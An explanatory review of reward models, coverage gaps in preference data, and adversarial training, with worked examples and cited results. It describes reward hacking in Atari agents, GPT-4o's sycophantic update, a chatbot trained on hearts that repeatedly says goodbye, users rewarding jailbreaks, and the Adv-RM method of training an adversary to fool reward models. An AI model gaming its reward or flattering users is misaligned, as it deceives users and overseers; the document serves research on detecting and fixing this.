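# Adversarial training for closing coverage gaps in learned models of human preferences

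## Reward models, user data and coverage gaps

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores each response or outcome by how much people would prefer it. Developers use reward models when nobody can write the goal as a formula, such as giving a helpful answer or having a robot pour a drink without spilling. They collect human judgments, fit the reward model to them, and then train a second system, the policy, to behave in ways that score well. For language models, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

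The reward model learns from a limited record of judgments and can be badly wrong about cases missing from that record. Adversarial training is one attempt to fix this. Developers use a search procedure to look for cases that the current model ranks wrongly, have someone determine the correct rankings, and retrain the model with those cases included.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, made the general case for learning rewards in this way. The system learns what to achieve from people's feedback on outcomes, and learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). They explicitly base their argument on the assumption that, for many tasks, people find it easier to evaluate a result than to produce the right behaviour. Reinforcement learning needs too many attempts for people to comment on each one, so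 the reward model scores them instead. People therefore never see most of the attempts it scores.

### From comparisons to scores

Most of the training data consists of comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Raters find this easier than giving scores. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that someone who could not decide between a reward of 7.3 and one of 8.1 may still be confident about which of two answers is more accurate.

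To turn picks into scores, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from the idea that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that A beats B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the score, gives:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

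The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a wide gap gives near certainty. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If two responses score 2.0 and 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a rater will pick the first response 82% of the time. The loss is 0.20 if the rater picked the first response and 1.70 if the rater picked the second, because the gap then counts as −1.5. Equal scores would give a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy training, gives the same reference value.

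The slope of the loss matters as much as its size, because it determines how strongly each comparison pushes the two scores. This push equals the probability the model assigned to the option the rater rejected, which is 0.18 if the model ranked the pair correctly and 0.82 if it did not. At this gap, a misranked pair therefore pushes the scores about four and a half times as hard as a correctly ranked one. This makes misranked pairs worth finding and adding to the data, since a missing pair contributes no gradient.

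The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, and its size varies widely. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes one built on a 72-billion-parameter model, for which a single pass over the data worked best. The reward model in *OR Else* has about one million trainable parameters on top of a small frozen language model. After three passes over 8,000 comparisons, it ordered only 60–61% of pairs correctly, even on data from its own training set, where guessing would get 50%. The experimenters then froze it and used it for every policy they trained.

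The formula uses only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. Zhao shows that adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Scores of 7 on one prompt and 3 on another therefore can't be used to tell which response is better in an absolute sense, and a high score doesn't guarantee quality.

### Training a policy against the score

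With a reward model in hand, developers let the policy generate responses, score each response, and adjust the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. (They can also leave the policy as it is, sample several responses and keep the one with the top score.) Pure maximisation would drive the policy towards whatever the reward model happens to score highest, errors included. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which is most often the language model as it stood after it had learned to follow instructions:

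objective = average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved. For each response that the new policy produces, it takes the logarithm of how much more probable that response has become, and averages the results. The number β sets the price of movement. For a fixed prompt, Zhao proves that the best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

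new probability of y = starting probability of y × e^(score of y / β) / Z

Here Z only makes the probabilities add up to one. The policy can still produce the same outputs as before, but their probabilities are reweighted exponentially by score. A large β keeps the policy close to the original, while a small β concentrates it on the highest-scoring outputs. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula gives a fair idea of how training shifts the policy and how strongly.

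### Coverage and coverage gaps

Coverage is the extent to which a reward model's training data contains the cases the model will be used on and the differences between those cases. A coverage gap is a set of cases that matter in use but whose correct ranking the training data does not determine.

Zhao gives the example of raters who often favour detailed answers over terse ones because the terse ones omit important qualifications. A reward model that scores answers for completeness and one that scores them for length fit such data equally well. The two models disagree when a long answer that omits the qualification is compared with a short answer that includes it. If the data contains no such pairs, or too few to matter, those pairs form a coverage gap, however many other comparisons it contains. Developers' choice of rejected responses can create a similar gap. If every rejected response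 is obviously bad, the model may learn about format and crude refusals but little about subtle falsehoods.

*Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) defines the term more narrowly. It represents what a user wants as a vector, and a gap is any such vector that lies farther than a fixed distance from every training vector. Distance is convenient because a program can compute it, but it would probably miss the length example, since a long, empty answer can closely resemble the long, good ones in the data. Theorists also define coverage as a formal condition on how well one policy's responses represent another's, as in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026).

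The reward model still returns a score for inputs inside a gap, but that score depends on the model's architecture, its earlier training and chance. The score may be right, so a gap is not necessarily an error. There is also little reason to expect the score to be moderate. Leike and colleagues note that networks built from the usual piecewise-linear units extrapolate linearly, so the estimated reward tends toward plus or minus infinity as inputs become more extreme.

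*Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (2026) tested three reward models that score robot behaviour. Their accuracy at ranking pairs of attempts was 0.72–0.77 on simple picking and placing, but only 0.52–0.62 on tool use. The paper attributes the drop to a shortage of recorded failures in the training data. That is plausible, but tool use is also harder to judge, so some of the drop might remain even with complete data.

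### Why an accurate reward model can fail in use

Developers normally test a reward model on held-out comparisons, which come from the same source as the training data but weren't used in training. A good result on this test is weaker evidence of the reward model's accuracy than it looks, because policy training changes which responses the reward model has to score.

Suppose one response in 1,000 from the starting policy is of an odd type that people dislike, but the reward model mistakenly scores it 5 points above all other responses, which score alike. If the comparisons come from the starting policy, about one held-out pair in 500 contains the odd type, and getting every such pair wrong lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, a loss too small to notice. Under the formula for the best policy, the odd type grows from 0.1% of responses to about 13% with β at 1, and to 96% with β at 0.5.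 The penalty for movement slows this shift, but it does so equally whether the high score is mistaken or deserved.

Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues that shows over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, in Atari games. The experimenters froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the reward according to the model rose while the true game score collapsed. The problem is easy to see here because a video game has a true score to compare with. The result in *Hero* is notable because a separate check found that learned rewards tracked true ones well in that game, although the two results need not come from the same trained model. Freezing the model was part of the problem, since nobody could correct a loophole once the agent had found it. Other experiments trained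 agents successfully on learned rewards, some of them in Atari games, so the collapse is not inevitable.

A reward model's accuracy depends on the pairs used to measure it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) explains that when a language model is the policy being trained, the reward model scores only the training prompts and the current policy's outputs, so accuracy on a benchmark made of other material can be misleading. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tested this by training policies against different reward models and measuring how much each policy improved according to a ground-truth reward. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark, correlated negatively with this improvement, while accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set predicted it substantially better. Combining several reward models helps with unfamiliar inputs but, according to *Preference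 learning in shades of gray* (2026), does not remove every blind spot that a policy could exploit.

### Passive, targeted and adversarial data

User data is the cheapest source of additional preference data, but it may not close coverage gaps. Most of it is passive, meaning that it records what users chose, rated or did in ordinary use, without anyone selecting the cases to learn from them. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point to OpenAI, whose enormous user base continuously supplies such feedback. Deliberate collection produces far less data. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) estimates that even well-funded projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of judgments, and considers full coverage too expensive to achieve. Usage logs are larger, but they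 mostly repeat what users already ask and what the deployed system already answers. If that system rarely writes short, complete answers, a million more logged choices may leave length and completeness as correlated as before.

In targeted training, developers choose cases because the reward model is uncertain, untested or wrong about them. For example, if several reward models trained on the same data from different random starts disagree about long, empty answers, developers might ask people to compare some of those answers with short, complete ones. New comparisons of the current policy's outputs can serve the same purpose, because they test the reward model on the kinds of output the policy has just started to produce.

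Adversarial training is targeted training in which a search procedure looks for the gaps. The adversary that runs the search may be a person, a program or a trained model. In the length example, a program could pad answers with empty sentences, keep the versions whose scores rise, and pass them to people to judge. Leike and colleagues proposed training agents to discover weaknesses in a reward model, with the user reviewing the failures and adding them to the feedback data. They took the idea from work on image classifiers, where the most effective defence against slightly altered inputs had been to train on them. Those alterations are normally too small to change the correct label, but padding an answer may well change how good it is, so somebody has to judge the new version. Leike and colleagues warn that this extra labelling could become unaffordable even if the method works.

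In adversarial imitation learning and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, as Sun and van der Schaar describe them, a discriminator learns to tell an expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner trains to fool it. Although both are called adversarial, neither method searches for cases that a model of human preferences ranks wrongly.

Ordinary policy training resembles an adversary's search, because optimizing for high scores also finds outputs that the reward model scores too highly. Adversarial training has people judge these outputs and adds them to the training data before a deployed policy can exploit the errors. Can this improve the reward model on whole kinds of cases it handles poorly, or only on the particular examples found? Under what conditions does it miss relevant cases?

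## What passive user data leaves undetermined

More comparisons make a reward model more precise only about differences that the compared responses contain. A reward with two features illustrates both this limit and how little targeted data would be needed to learn about the other differences.

### A reward with two features

Suppose the value of a piece of advice depends on its helpfulness, h, and on its concealed risk, c, meaning a danger that the advice doesn't mention, such as a hidden fee or a bad interaction between two medicines. Each feature has a true weight of size 1:

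true reward = h − c

The reward model has the right form, score = w_h × h + w_c × c, but it has to learn both weights from choices. For now, assume that users choose as they would if they knew about the risk. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a user then picks response A over response B with probability

σ(w_h × (h_A − h_B) + w_c × (c_A − c_B))

If both responses in every logged pair carry the same concealed risk, the second difference is always zero and w_c drops out. Setting w_c to −1, 0 or +5 gives every recorded choice the same probability, so the training loss is also the same.

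The precision of an estimated weight depends on the number of pairs and on p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the choice. For a pair that differs by one unit in a feature of weight 1, p is 0.73 and p(1 − p) is about 0.197. After n such pairs, the standard error of the weight is 1/√(0.197n). A million logged pairs that differ by one unit in helpfulness therefore give w_h a standard error of about 0.002, but give no estimate of w_c. One hundred targeted pairs that match in helpfulness and differ by one unit in concealed risk give w_c a standard error of about 0.23. A 95% interval centred on the true value would run from −1.44 to −0.56, enough to establish that the risk counts against a response. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 510 pairs.

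If w_c starts at zero, it might stay there without the targeted pairs. A risky answer with h = 2 and c = 3 would then score 2, and an ordinary answer with h = 1 and c = 0 would score 1. Their true rewards are −1 and 1, so a policy that always gives the higher-scoring answer loses two units of true reward each time.

### Features that vary together

Real logs usually contain some variation in every feature, but features often move together. Suppose that bolder advice tends to be both more helpful and riskier, so that across the logged pairs the differences in h and the differences in c have a correlation ρ of 0.99. Compared with uncorrelated features, the variance of each estimated weight grows by a factor of

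1 / (1 − ρ²) = 1 / 0.0199 ≈ 50

The factor is exact for ordinary linear regression and approximate for Bradley–Terry choices, some of which carry more information than others. To estimate w_c with the same precision, developers would need about 50 logged pairs for every targeted pair that varies only concealed risk, if the differences are of similar size.

The log does show how users respond when helpfulness and risk rise together. In this example, the added risk cancels the gain in helpfulness, so users look almost indifferent. Weights of 1 and −1 fit such choices, but weights of 0 and 0 fit them nearly as well. A large enough log would distinguish these two pairs of weights, unless the features had a correlation of exactly 1.

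Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) found in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that the same thing happens with real text. They took responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with ratings of each response for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, used it to label pairs of responses, and built training sets that varied in how strongly the two ratings were correlated. They trained reward models on only the texts and the labels, then tested them on new pairs with the same correlation as in training and on new pairs with a negative correlation.

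| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 lowers performance by 1.7 points on familiar pairs and 6.7 points on unfamiliar ones. A developer who tested only on familiar pairs would hardly notice the drop. A correlation of 0.6 is not extreme, since the correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63.

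### Coverage coefficients

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out the general case. They describe each response a to a prompt s by a list of d features, φ(s, a), and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, with weights θ*. They treat the features as known and fixed. In a language model, the features would be what the network computes just before its last layer. The variation in n logged pairs goes into a matrix:

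Σ = (1/n) × the sum over pairs of (φ(s, a₁) − φ(s, a₀))(φ(s, a₁) − φ(s, a₀))ᵀ

With two features, this is a two-by-two table. The diagonal holds the average squared difference in each feature, and the other two entries hold the average product of the differences. If the pairs never differ in concealed risk, every entry except the one for helpfulness is zero.

Zhu and colleagues show that the error e of the standard fit, measured as √(eᵀΣe), shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n). This measure counts errors only in directions where the data vary. If the pairs never differ in concealed risk, an error in w_c adds nothing to it, so the guarantee holds however wrong w_c is.

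To find out whether the gap matters for a policy, one has to ask which direction the policy needs. That is what the coverage coefficient measures:

coverage coefficient = ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ* − v)‖

In this formula, φ* is the average feature list of the responses that the best policy would give, v is a reference point, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number that ensures the inverse exists. The double bars stand for ordinary length. The formula needs a reference point because comparisons fix only differences between scores, and Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature list in the data. A large coefficient means that the logged pairs vary little in the direction from v to φ*.

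In the log with a correlation of 0.99, differences of average squared size 1, and a negligible λ, the coefficient is 1.0 for a response with one unit more helpfulness and one unit more concealed risk than the reference. If the response instead has one unit less risk, the coefficient is 14. With uncorrelated features, it would have been 1.4 in both cases. The log therefore covers the responses people would most like to have much less well than the kind it mostly contains. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, over problems with the same coefficient, no method can guarantee a loss much smaller than the coefficient times √(d/n). Making up for a tenfold higher coefficient therefore takes about a hundred times as many pairs.

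### Scoring by a lower confidence bound

If developers can't get better data, they can at least stop the policy from chasing scores that the data don't support. Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic estimator starts from the standard fit and collects all the weights that remain plausible, meaning those within a distance f of the fit, with distance measured through Σ. It then values each policy by the lowest average score that any plausible weights would give it, and picks the policy for which this lowest score is highest. The calculation reduces to a penalty:

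pessimistic value = estimated value − f × the policy's own coverage coefficient

f = C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²)

Here δ is the accepted chance that the true weights lie outside the plausible set, B is a limit on the size of the weights, C is a constant, and γ is a floor on the p(1 − p) term from the two-feature example. More data shrinks f, and better coverage shrinks the coverage coefficient. The policy this method picks loses at most a constant times f times the best policy's coverage coefficient, so only the best policy needs good coverage.

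The standard fit has no such guarantee. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which the standard fit's expected loss is at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons n, while the pessimistic estimator's loss falls in proportion to 1/√n. This proves that the failure is possible, but because they designed the problem to produce it, the result is little evidence of how common the failure is.

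Suppose again that concealed risk doesn't vary in the log. Developers know that w_h is 1, but they know only that w_c is between −2 and 2. Both features are measured relative to a typical logged response. There is now a third option, a careful answer that warns of a danger the typical response leaves out.

| Response | h | c | True reward | Score if w_c = 0 | Lowest plausible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
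| Risky answer | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −4 |
| Ordinary answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Careful answer | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The standard score ranks the risky answer highest. The pessimistic score ranks the ordinary answer highest, which avoids the harm but misses the best option, because it penalises any departure in concealed risk, upwards or downwards. The penalties would be the same if people liked whatever c measures. Pessimism limits the damage from not knowing w_c but doesn't help the developers learn it.

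For a full neural network, the calculation may not be feasible. Zhu and colleagues regard the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy as a rough substitute and see their analysis as justifying it. The match is imprecise because the starting policy can itself produce responses that nobody has compared. Even the exact calculation can mislead, because if concealed risk isn't among the features, Σ has no row for it and the coefficient can still look excellent.

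### Low training error with high regret

A reward model with a very small average error can still lead to high regret, which is the amount of true reward that a policy loses compared with the best one available. Two quantities limit how far the learned reward can mislead about a policy, according to *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026): the reward model's error on its training distribution, and a coefficient for how far the policy's outputs have moved away from that distribution. The coefficient amplifies the error. One way to see this is through the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives

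average error on the policy's outputs ≤ √(average squared training error) × √(average squared density ratio)

The density ratio is an output's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the training distribution, and it is averaged over the training data.

Suppose a risky answer makes up one in 10,000 training outputs, and the reward model overrates it by 3 units but scores every other output correctly. The root-mean-square training error is only 0.03. A policy that always gives the risky answer makes it 10,000 times as probable as it was in training, so the second factor is 100. The bound is therefore 0.03 × 100 = 3, which equals the actual error on this policy's outputs. If the alternative was the ordinary answer, the regret is 2.

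The failure requires a bad response that is rare in the training data, an overestimate large enough to rank it above the good ones, and a policy that moves far enough to reach it. Low error does guarantee low regret when every possible response is common enough in the training data. If each has probability at least q, a root-mean-square error of ε limits the error on any single response to ε/√q, and the regret from always taking the top-scoring response to twice that. With q at one in 10,000 and ε at 0.001, no score is off by more than 0.1 and the regret is at most 0.2. For open-ended text, q is so close to zero that the bound is too large to be useful. The inequality itself also requires that the policy never produce anything that had zero probability in the training data, which the 2026 paper states as an assumption.

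A more recent theorem, in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), identifies which cases the data should cover. Gradually blending the learned reward into the true reward produces a range of policies, from the best under the learned reward to the best under the true one. The regret depends on how accurate the learned reward is on the queried cases and how well those cases cover this range. In the two-feature example, blending moves w_c from 0 to −1, so the queries should include both the risky answers that the current model favours and the careful ones that people would favour. Since nobody knows the true reward in advance, the paper has developers specify a class of rewards that might be true and plan for the worst of them.

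### Who responds, what they saw and what they noticed

Users rarely give explicit feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied the heart emoji that Meta's users can attach to a chatbot's message, and found that about 0.1% of messages received one. The hearts clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied what users type next. It sampled 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users shared in return for free access to GPT models, and used a language model to classify each follow-up message. About 82% contained no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

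These shares depend heavily on definitions. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, annotated 109 conversations by hand, some of them also from WildChat, and found feedback in more than half of the user messages at later turns, though they counted rephrased requests and requests for clarification as negative feedback. When they tested automatic detection, GPT-4o-mini caught only 36% of the feedback in the fully annotated conversations, even with their improved prompt. A stronger classifier did well in Peng and colleagues' own spot check of 200 messages.

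Developers then filter the data further. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trained on WildChat but kept only users with enough conversation history and meaningful feedback. The filter makes sense for data quality, but it probably removes people who left after one bad answer. For complex reasoning, the paper found no open dataset of real users, so it used simulated users who asked mathematics questions and pointed out errors.

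Users can also react only to what the deployed system showed them. A heart reaction or a complaint usually concerns a single response, and the log doesn't record what that user would have thought of a different one.

The last filter is what users notice, so here we drop the earlier assumption that they know about the risk. Suppose the logged pairs do differ in concealed risk, but users can't see it and choose on helpfulness alone. The data then determine w_c to be 0. With a million pairs, the standard error would be only a few thousandths, even though the weight would be wrong by a full unit. The standard error describes how well the model predicts users' choices, and those choices differ from what users would want if they knew about the risk. Collecting more choices can't remove the error in the weight, and neither can pessimism, which protects only against weights the data have left undetermined.

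Users sometimes notice a property and reward it for reasons the developers don't share. Liu and colleagues found that prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random prompts. In the examples the researchers read, users tended to praise the system for not refusing improper requests. In logs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, many of the praised exchanges were attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules.

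### Confounding

Confounding arises when something about users affects both which cases they judge and how they judge them. This is likely in passive data because users write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions and also prefer more technical answers. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to favour technical answers for anyone who asks a specialised question, even though it is experts who prefer them.

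The two-feature example can go wrong in the same way. Suppose cautious users ask about savings accounts, where answers hardly differ in concealed risk, and gamblers ask about speculative trades, where answers differ a lot. Almost all the evidence about w_c comes from people who don't mind risk, so the model learns a weight near zero and applies it when a cautious user first asks about a trade. Adding more users of both types wouldn't fix this, because they would ask the same kinds of questions.

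Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out three assumptions under which logged choices reveal how people would judge other responses. First, the recorded choice must be the one that person would make for that pair. Second, which person judges a text must be unrelated to how they would judge it. Third, every combination of the features that matter must have some chance of appearing. Developers can relax the second assumption by modelling types of user separately, but the third must then hold within each type. The assumptions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that weaker ones may be enough when the data come from several different settings.

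Researchers tested this problem on a dataset in which some prompts ask for help and others try to provoke harmful answers. In the original data, people judged responses to the first group for helpfulness and responses to the second for harmlessness. An augmented version adds synthetic labels for the opposite combinations, which let the researchers control how often the judging criterion matched the type of prompt. When the two always matched in training, all three reward models scored just under 55% accuracy on the combinations they hadn't seen, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy rose as the researchers added more of those combinations to the training data.

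Giving the model separate outputs for the two objectives also helped, as did adding a second network that pushed the model to discard information about the objective from its shared representation. This version is called adversarial, although the second network doesn't search for failures. Neither change was enough when there was no overlap. The task was also easier than it would be in practice, because the models were given each judge's objective, which a company would normally have to guess.

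### Training on hearts and thumbs

To train a policy with the hearts, Han and colleagues first fitted a reward model to predict whether a message would get one, using a million examples, 10% of them with a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. They then trained two policies, one with a moderate weight on this score and one with a high weight, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared both with a baseline on at least a million prompts each.

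The rate of hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and by 28% with the high one, from 0.1% of messages to about 0.11% and 0.128%. The 9.7% figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 19%. The score from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4% and 16%. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and 2.8%, and both policies asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. At the high weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still writing.

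In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. Han and colleagues observe that users tend to give hearts when they close a conversation. Most likely, a pleasant ending leads to both the goodbye and the heart, and the policy learned to produce the goodbye without the pleasant ending. Pairs showing the same mid-conversation message with and without a goodbye would have separated the effect of the goodbye from that of a pleasant ending, but such pairs were unlikely to appear in the log.

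The reward model also penalised justified refusals, because people rarely respond to a refusal with a heart. Filtering the training data helped only marginally, so Han and colleagues left the bias in and relied on the safety reward to counteract it. They judged that the heart score, used alone, would overweight a narrow quality, mostly positive tone. Its correlation of 0.95, though high, shows only that the model predicts hearts well.

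A similar signal played some part in the best-known failure of this kind. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and said ChatGPT had 500 million users a week.

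On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that removes the thumbs signal alone, so it is unclear how much that signal contributed.

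The pre-release tests had the same gap as the training data. OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good but included none for sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in live trials liked it, as one would expect if the update had trained the model to please them. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users had responded well. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. User feedback was among the signals it monitored that weekend, so passive data helped expose the problem, but only after the update had reached everyone.

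### What user data can cover, and the case for intervening

User data can still be a good source in general. Peng and colleagues trained reward models only on 186,000 responses from WildChat, labelled according to how users reacted. On the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark that checks whether style and length mislead a reward model, their larger model scored 69.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On RewardBench, an older benchmark, their model did worse than seven of the eight. Peng and colleagues suggest that users complain about long, wrong answers, which would give the log the comparisons needed to separate length from quality. They also found that the same amount of data produced better models when it came from ten times as many users. Passive data can evidently close a gap when users run into the relevant cases, notice what is wrong and say so.

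Users often objected to refusals that were correct, so their negative reactions were unreliable labels for refusals. Peng and colleagues had a language model review these reactions, and it corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the dataset. In their smaller model, the correction raised accuracy on prompts that call for a refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary prompts, which call for a helpful answer, from 97.0% to 72.0%. Part of the change was therefore a general shift towards refusing, though the average of the two figures still rose from 63% to 81%. The rest of the data could not produce this gain, which came from correcting a few hundred labels with a known fault, using a judgment about safety that the users had not supplied.

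Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that developers should move from passive collection to targeted interventions that deliberately vary the relevant features. Their ideal is a randomised experiment that assigns prompts and responses at random to a representative group of people. They did not run one, but they offer indirect evidence that reward models generalised better when existing data contained the missing combinations. The arithmetic of the two-feature example also supports targeted collection, since 100 targeted pairs supplied what a million logged pairs lacked. However, whoever writes those 100 pairs must already suspect that concealed risk matters and be able to recognise it in a response.

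## Finding failures with an automated adversary

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) proposed using adversarial training to find cases on which a reward model and human judges disagree, so that developers could find failures they didn't already suspect. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) notes that the 2016 paper did not implement the idea, and that relying on human annotators in this way would be expensive and difficult. An adversary that learns by trial and error has to write thousands of responses before it gets good at finding failures, and people can't judge them all.

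An automated search needs a stand-in for human judgment while it runs. In school mathematics, a program can check the answer. For open-ended text, researchers have used a second reward model, a policy whose behavior they know, or a language model judge. The choice of stand-in largely determines which failures the search can find.

### Searching for disagreement

Bukharin and colleagues' system, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) explains that reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on inputs unlike that data. The data doesn't force two models to agree inside a coverage gap, so a large difference between their scores, called ensemble disagreement, is a sign that a response may lie in a gap.

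Let R₁ be the score from the target, the reward model under attack, and R₂ the score from the second model. Both are on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The adversary starts as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model. It writes responses to ordinary prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn a high reward:

adversary's reward = R₁ − λR₂, if R₁ > T

adversary's reward = R₁ − C, otherwise

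The threshold T is the average score that the target gives to the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. Bukharin and colleagues tried λ values of 8, 10 and 12. C is a penalty large enough that any response below the threshold earns the adversary less reward than any response above it.

Three invented responses illustrate why the objective has this form. Here T is 0, λ is 10 and C is 25.

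| Response | R₁ | R₂ | R₁ − R₂ | R₁ − 10R₂ | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent answer | 3.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Fluent answer that ignores the question | 0.3 | −2.0 | 2.3 | 20.3 | 20.3 |
| Gibberish | −1.5 | −3.0 | 1.5 | 28.5 | −26.5 |

Plain disagreement, R₁ − R₂, is largest for the excellent answer, which both models rate above average, though by different amounts. Multiplying R₂ by 10 rules out that answer but makes the difference largest for the gibberish, which doesn't expose a failure because the target already scores it low. Only the full objective selects the evasive answer, which the target wrongly rates above average.

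Bukharin and colleagues tested these parts in a synthetic experiment in which a large reward model, the gold reward, stood in for true preferences. They used it to label a public dataset, then trained two smaller reward models on the labels, changing only the random order of the data between them. They counted an attack as a strict success if the target scored the response above average while the gold reward scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. The complete method succeeded 93% of the time on the prompts used to train the adversary. The rate fell to 16% without the unequal weights and to zero without the threshold.

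With λ near 10, the objective depends mostly on R₂, the second model. The adversary effectively searches for responses that R₂ rates very low among those that the target rates above average.

After training the adversary, Bukharin and colleagues filter its responses, keeping only those where R₁ is above T and R₁ − λR₂ has a z-score above 1.96. The z-score is the number of standard deviations above the mean for responses from the starting policy. If those responses average 0 with a standard deviation of 9, the evasive answer has a z-score of 20.3/9, or about 2.3, and passes. If the values follow a bell curve, only about 2.5% of ordinary responses would have a z-score above 1.96. Skipping the filter lowered strict success from 93% to 73%.

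Disagreement predicts quality much better at the extremes than in the ordinary range. Its correlation with the gold reward was −0.05 among responses from the starting policy and −0.70 among the adversary's responses. Part of this difference is probably statistical, since ordinary responses vary little in disagreement and correlations over a narrow range tend to be weak. Still, it suggests that developers should use extreme disagreement to flag suspicious responses, and be wary of subtracting disagreement from every score during policy training, as some ensemble methods do. For most responses, that subtraction may add more noise than information.

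### Attacks on large reward models

In the synthetic experiment, Adv-RM found a wrongly ranked pair for all 128 prompts, with four attempts per prompt. Older attacks, designed for text classifiers, did much worse. Swapping words for synonyms worked on 19% of prompts, and rewriting the response in another style worked on none.

Ordinary over-optimisation was also a poor way to find failures. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy against the target reward model for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, and its responses produced a wrongly ranked pair for only 8% of prompts. Many of the responses were still good answers with a quirk such as excessive formatting. An adversary rewarded for responses that are low in quality but score highly finds failures that policy training might reach only later, or not at all.

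The researchers then attacked three public reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. An attack succeeded if the target scored the adversary's response higher than an alternative but the judge preferred the alternative. Four people, who didn't know which method had produced a response, judged 50 pairs per method. Two language models judged responses to 128 prompts, and their preference counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the two responses was reversed.

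| Target | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The best of the other methods reached 18–24% with human judges, depending on the target. The attack worked nearly as often on the 340-billion-parameter model as on the 70-billion one, so the larger model was not obviously more resistant. The human figures have standard errors of about 5 points, which is too large to rank the two Nemotron models.

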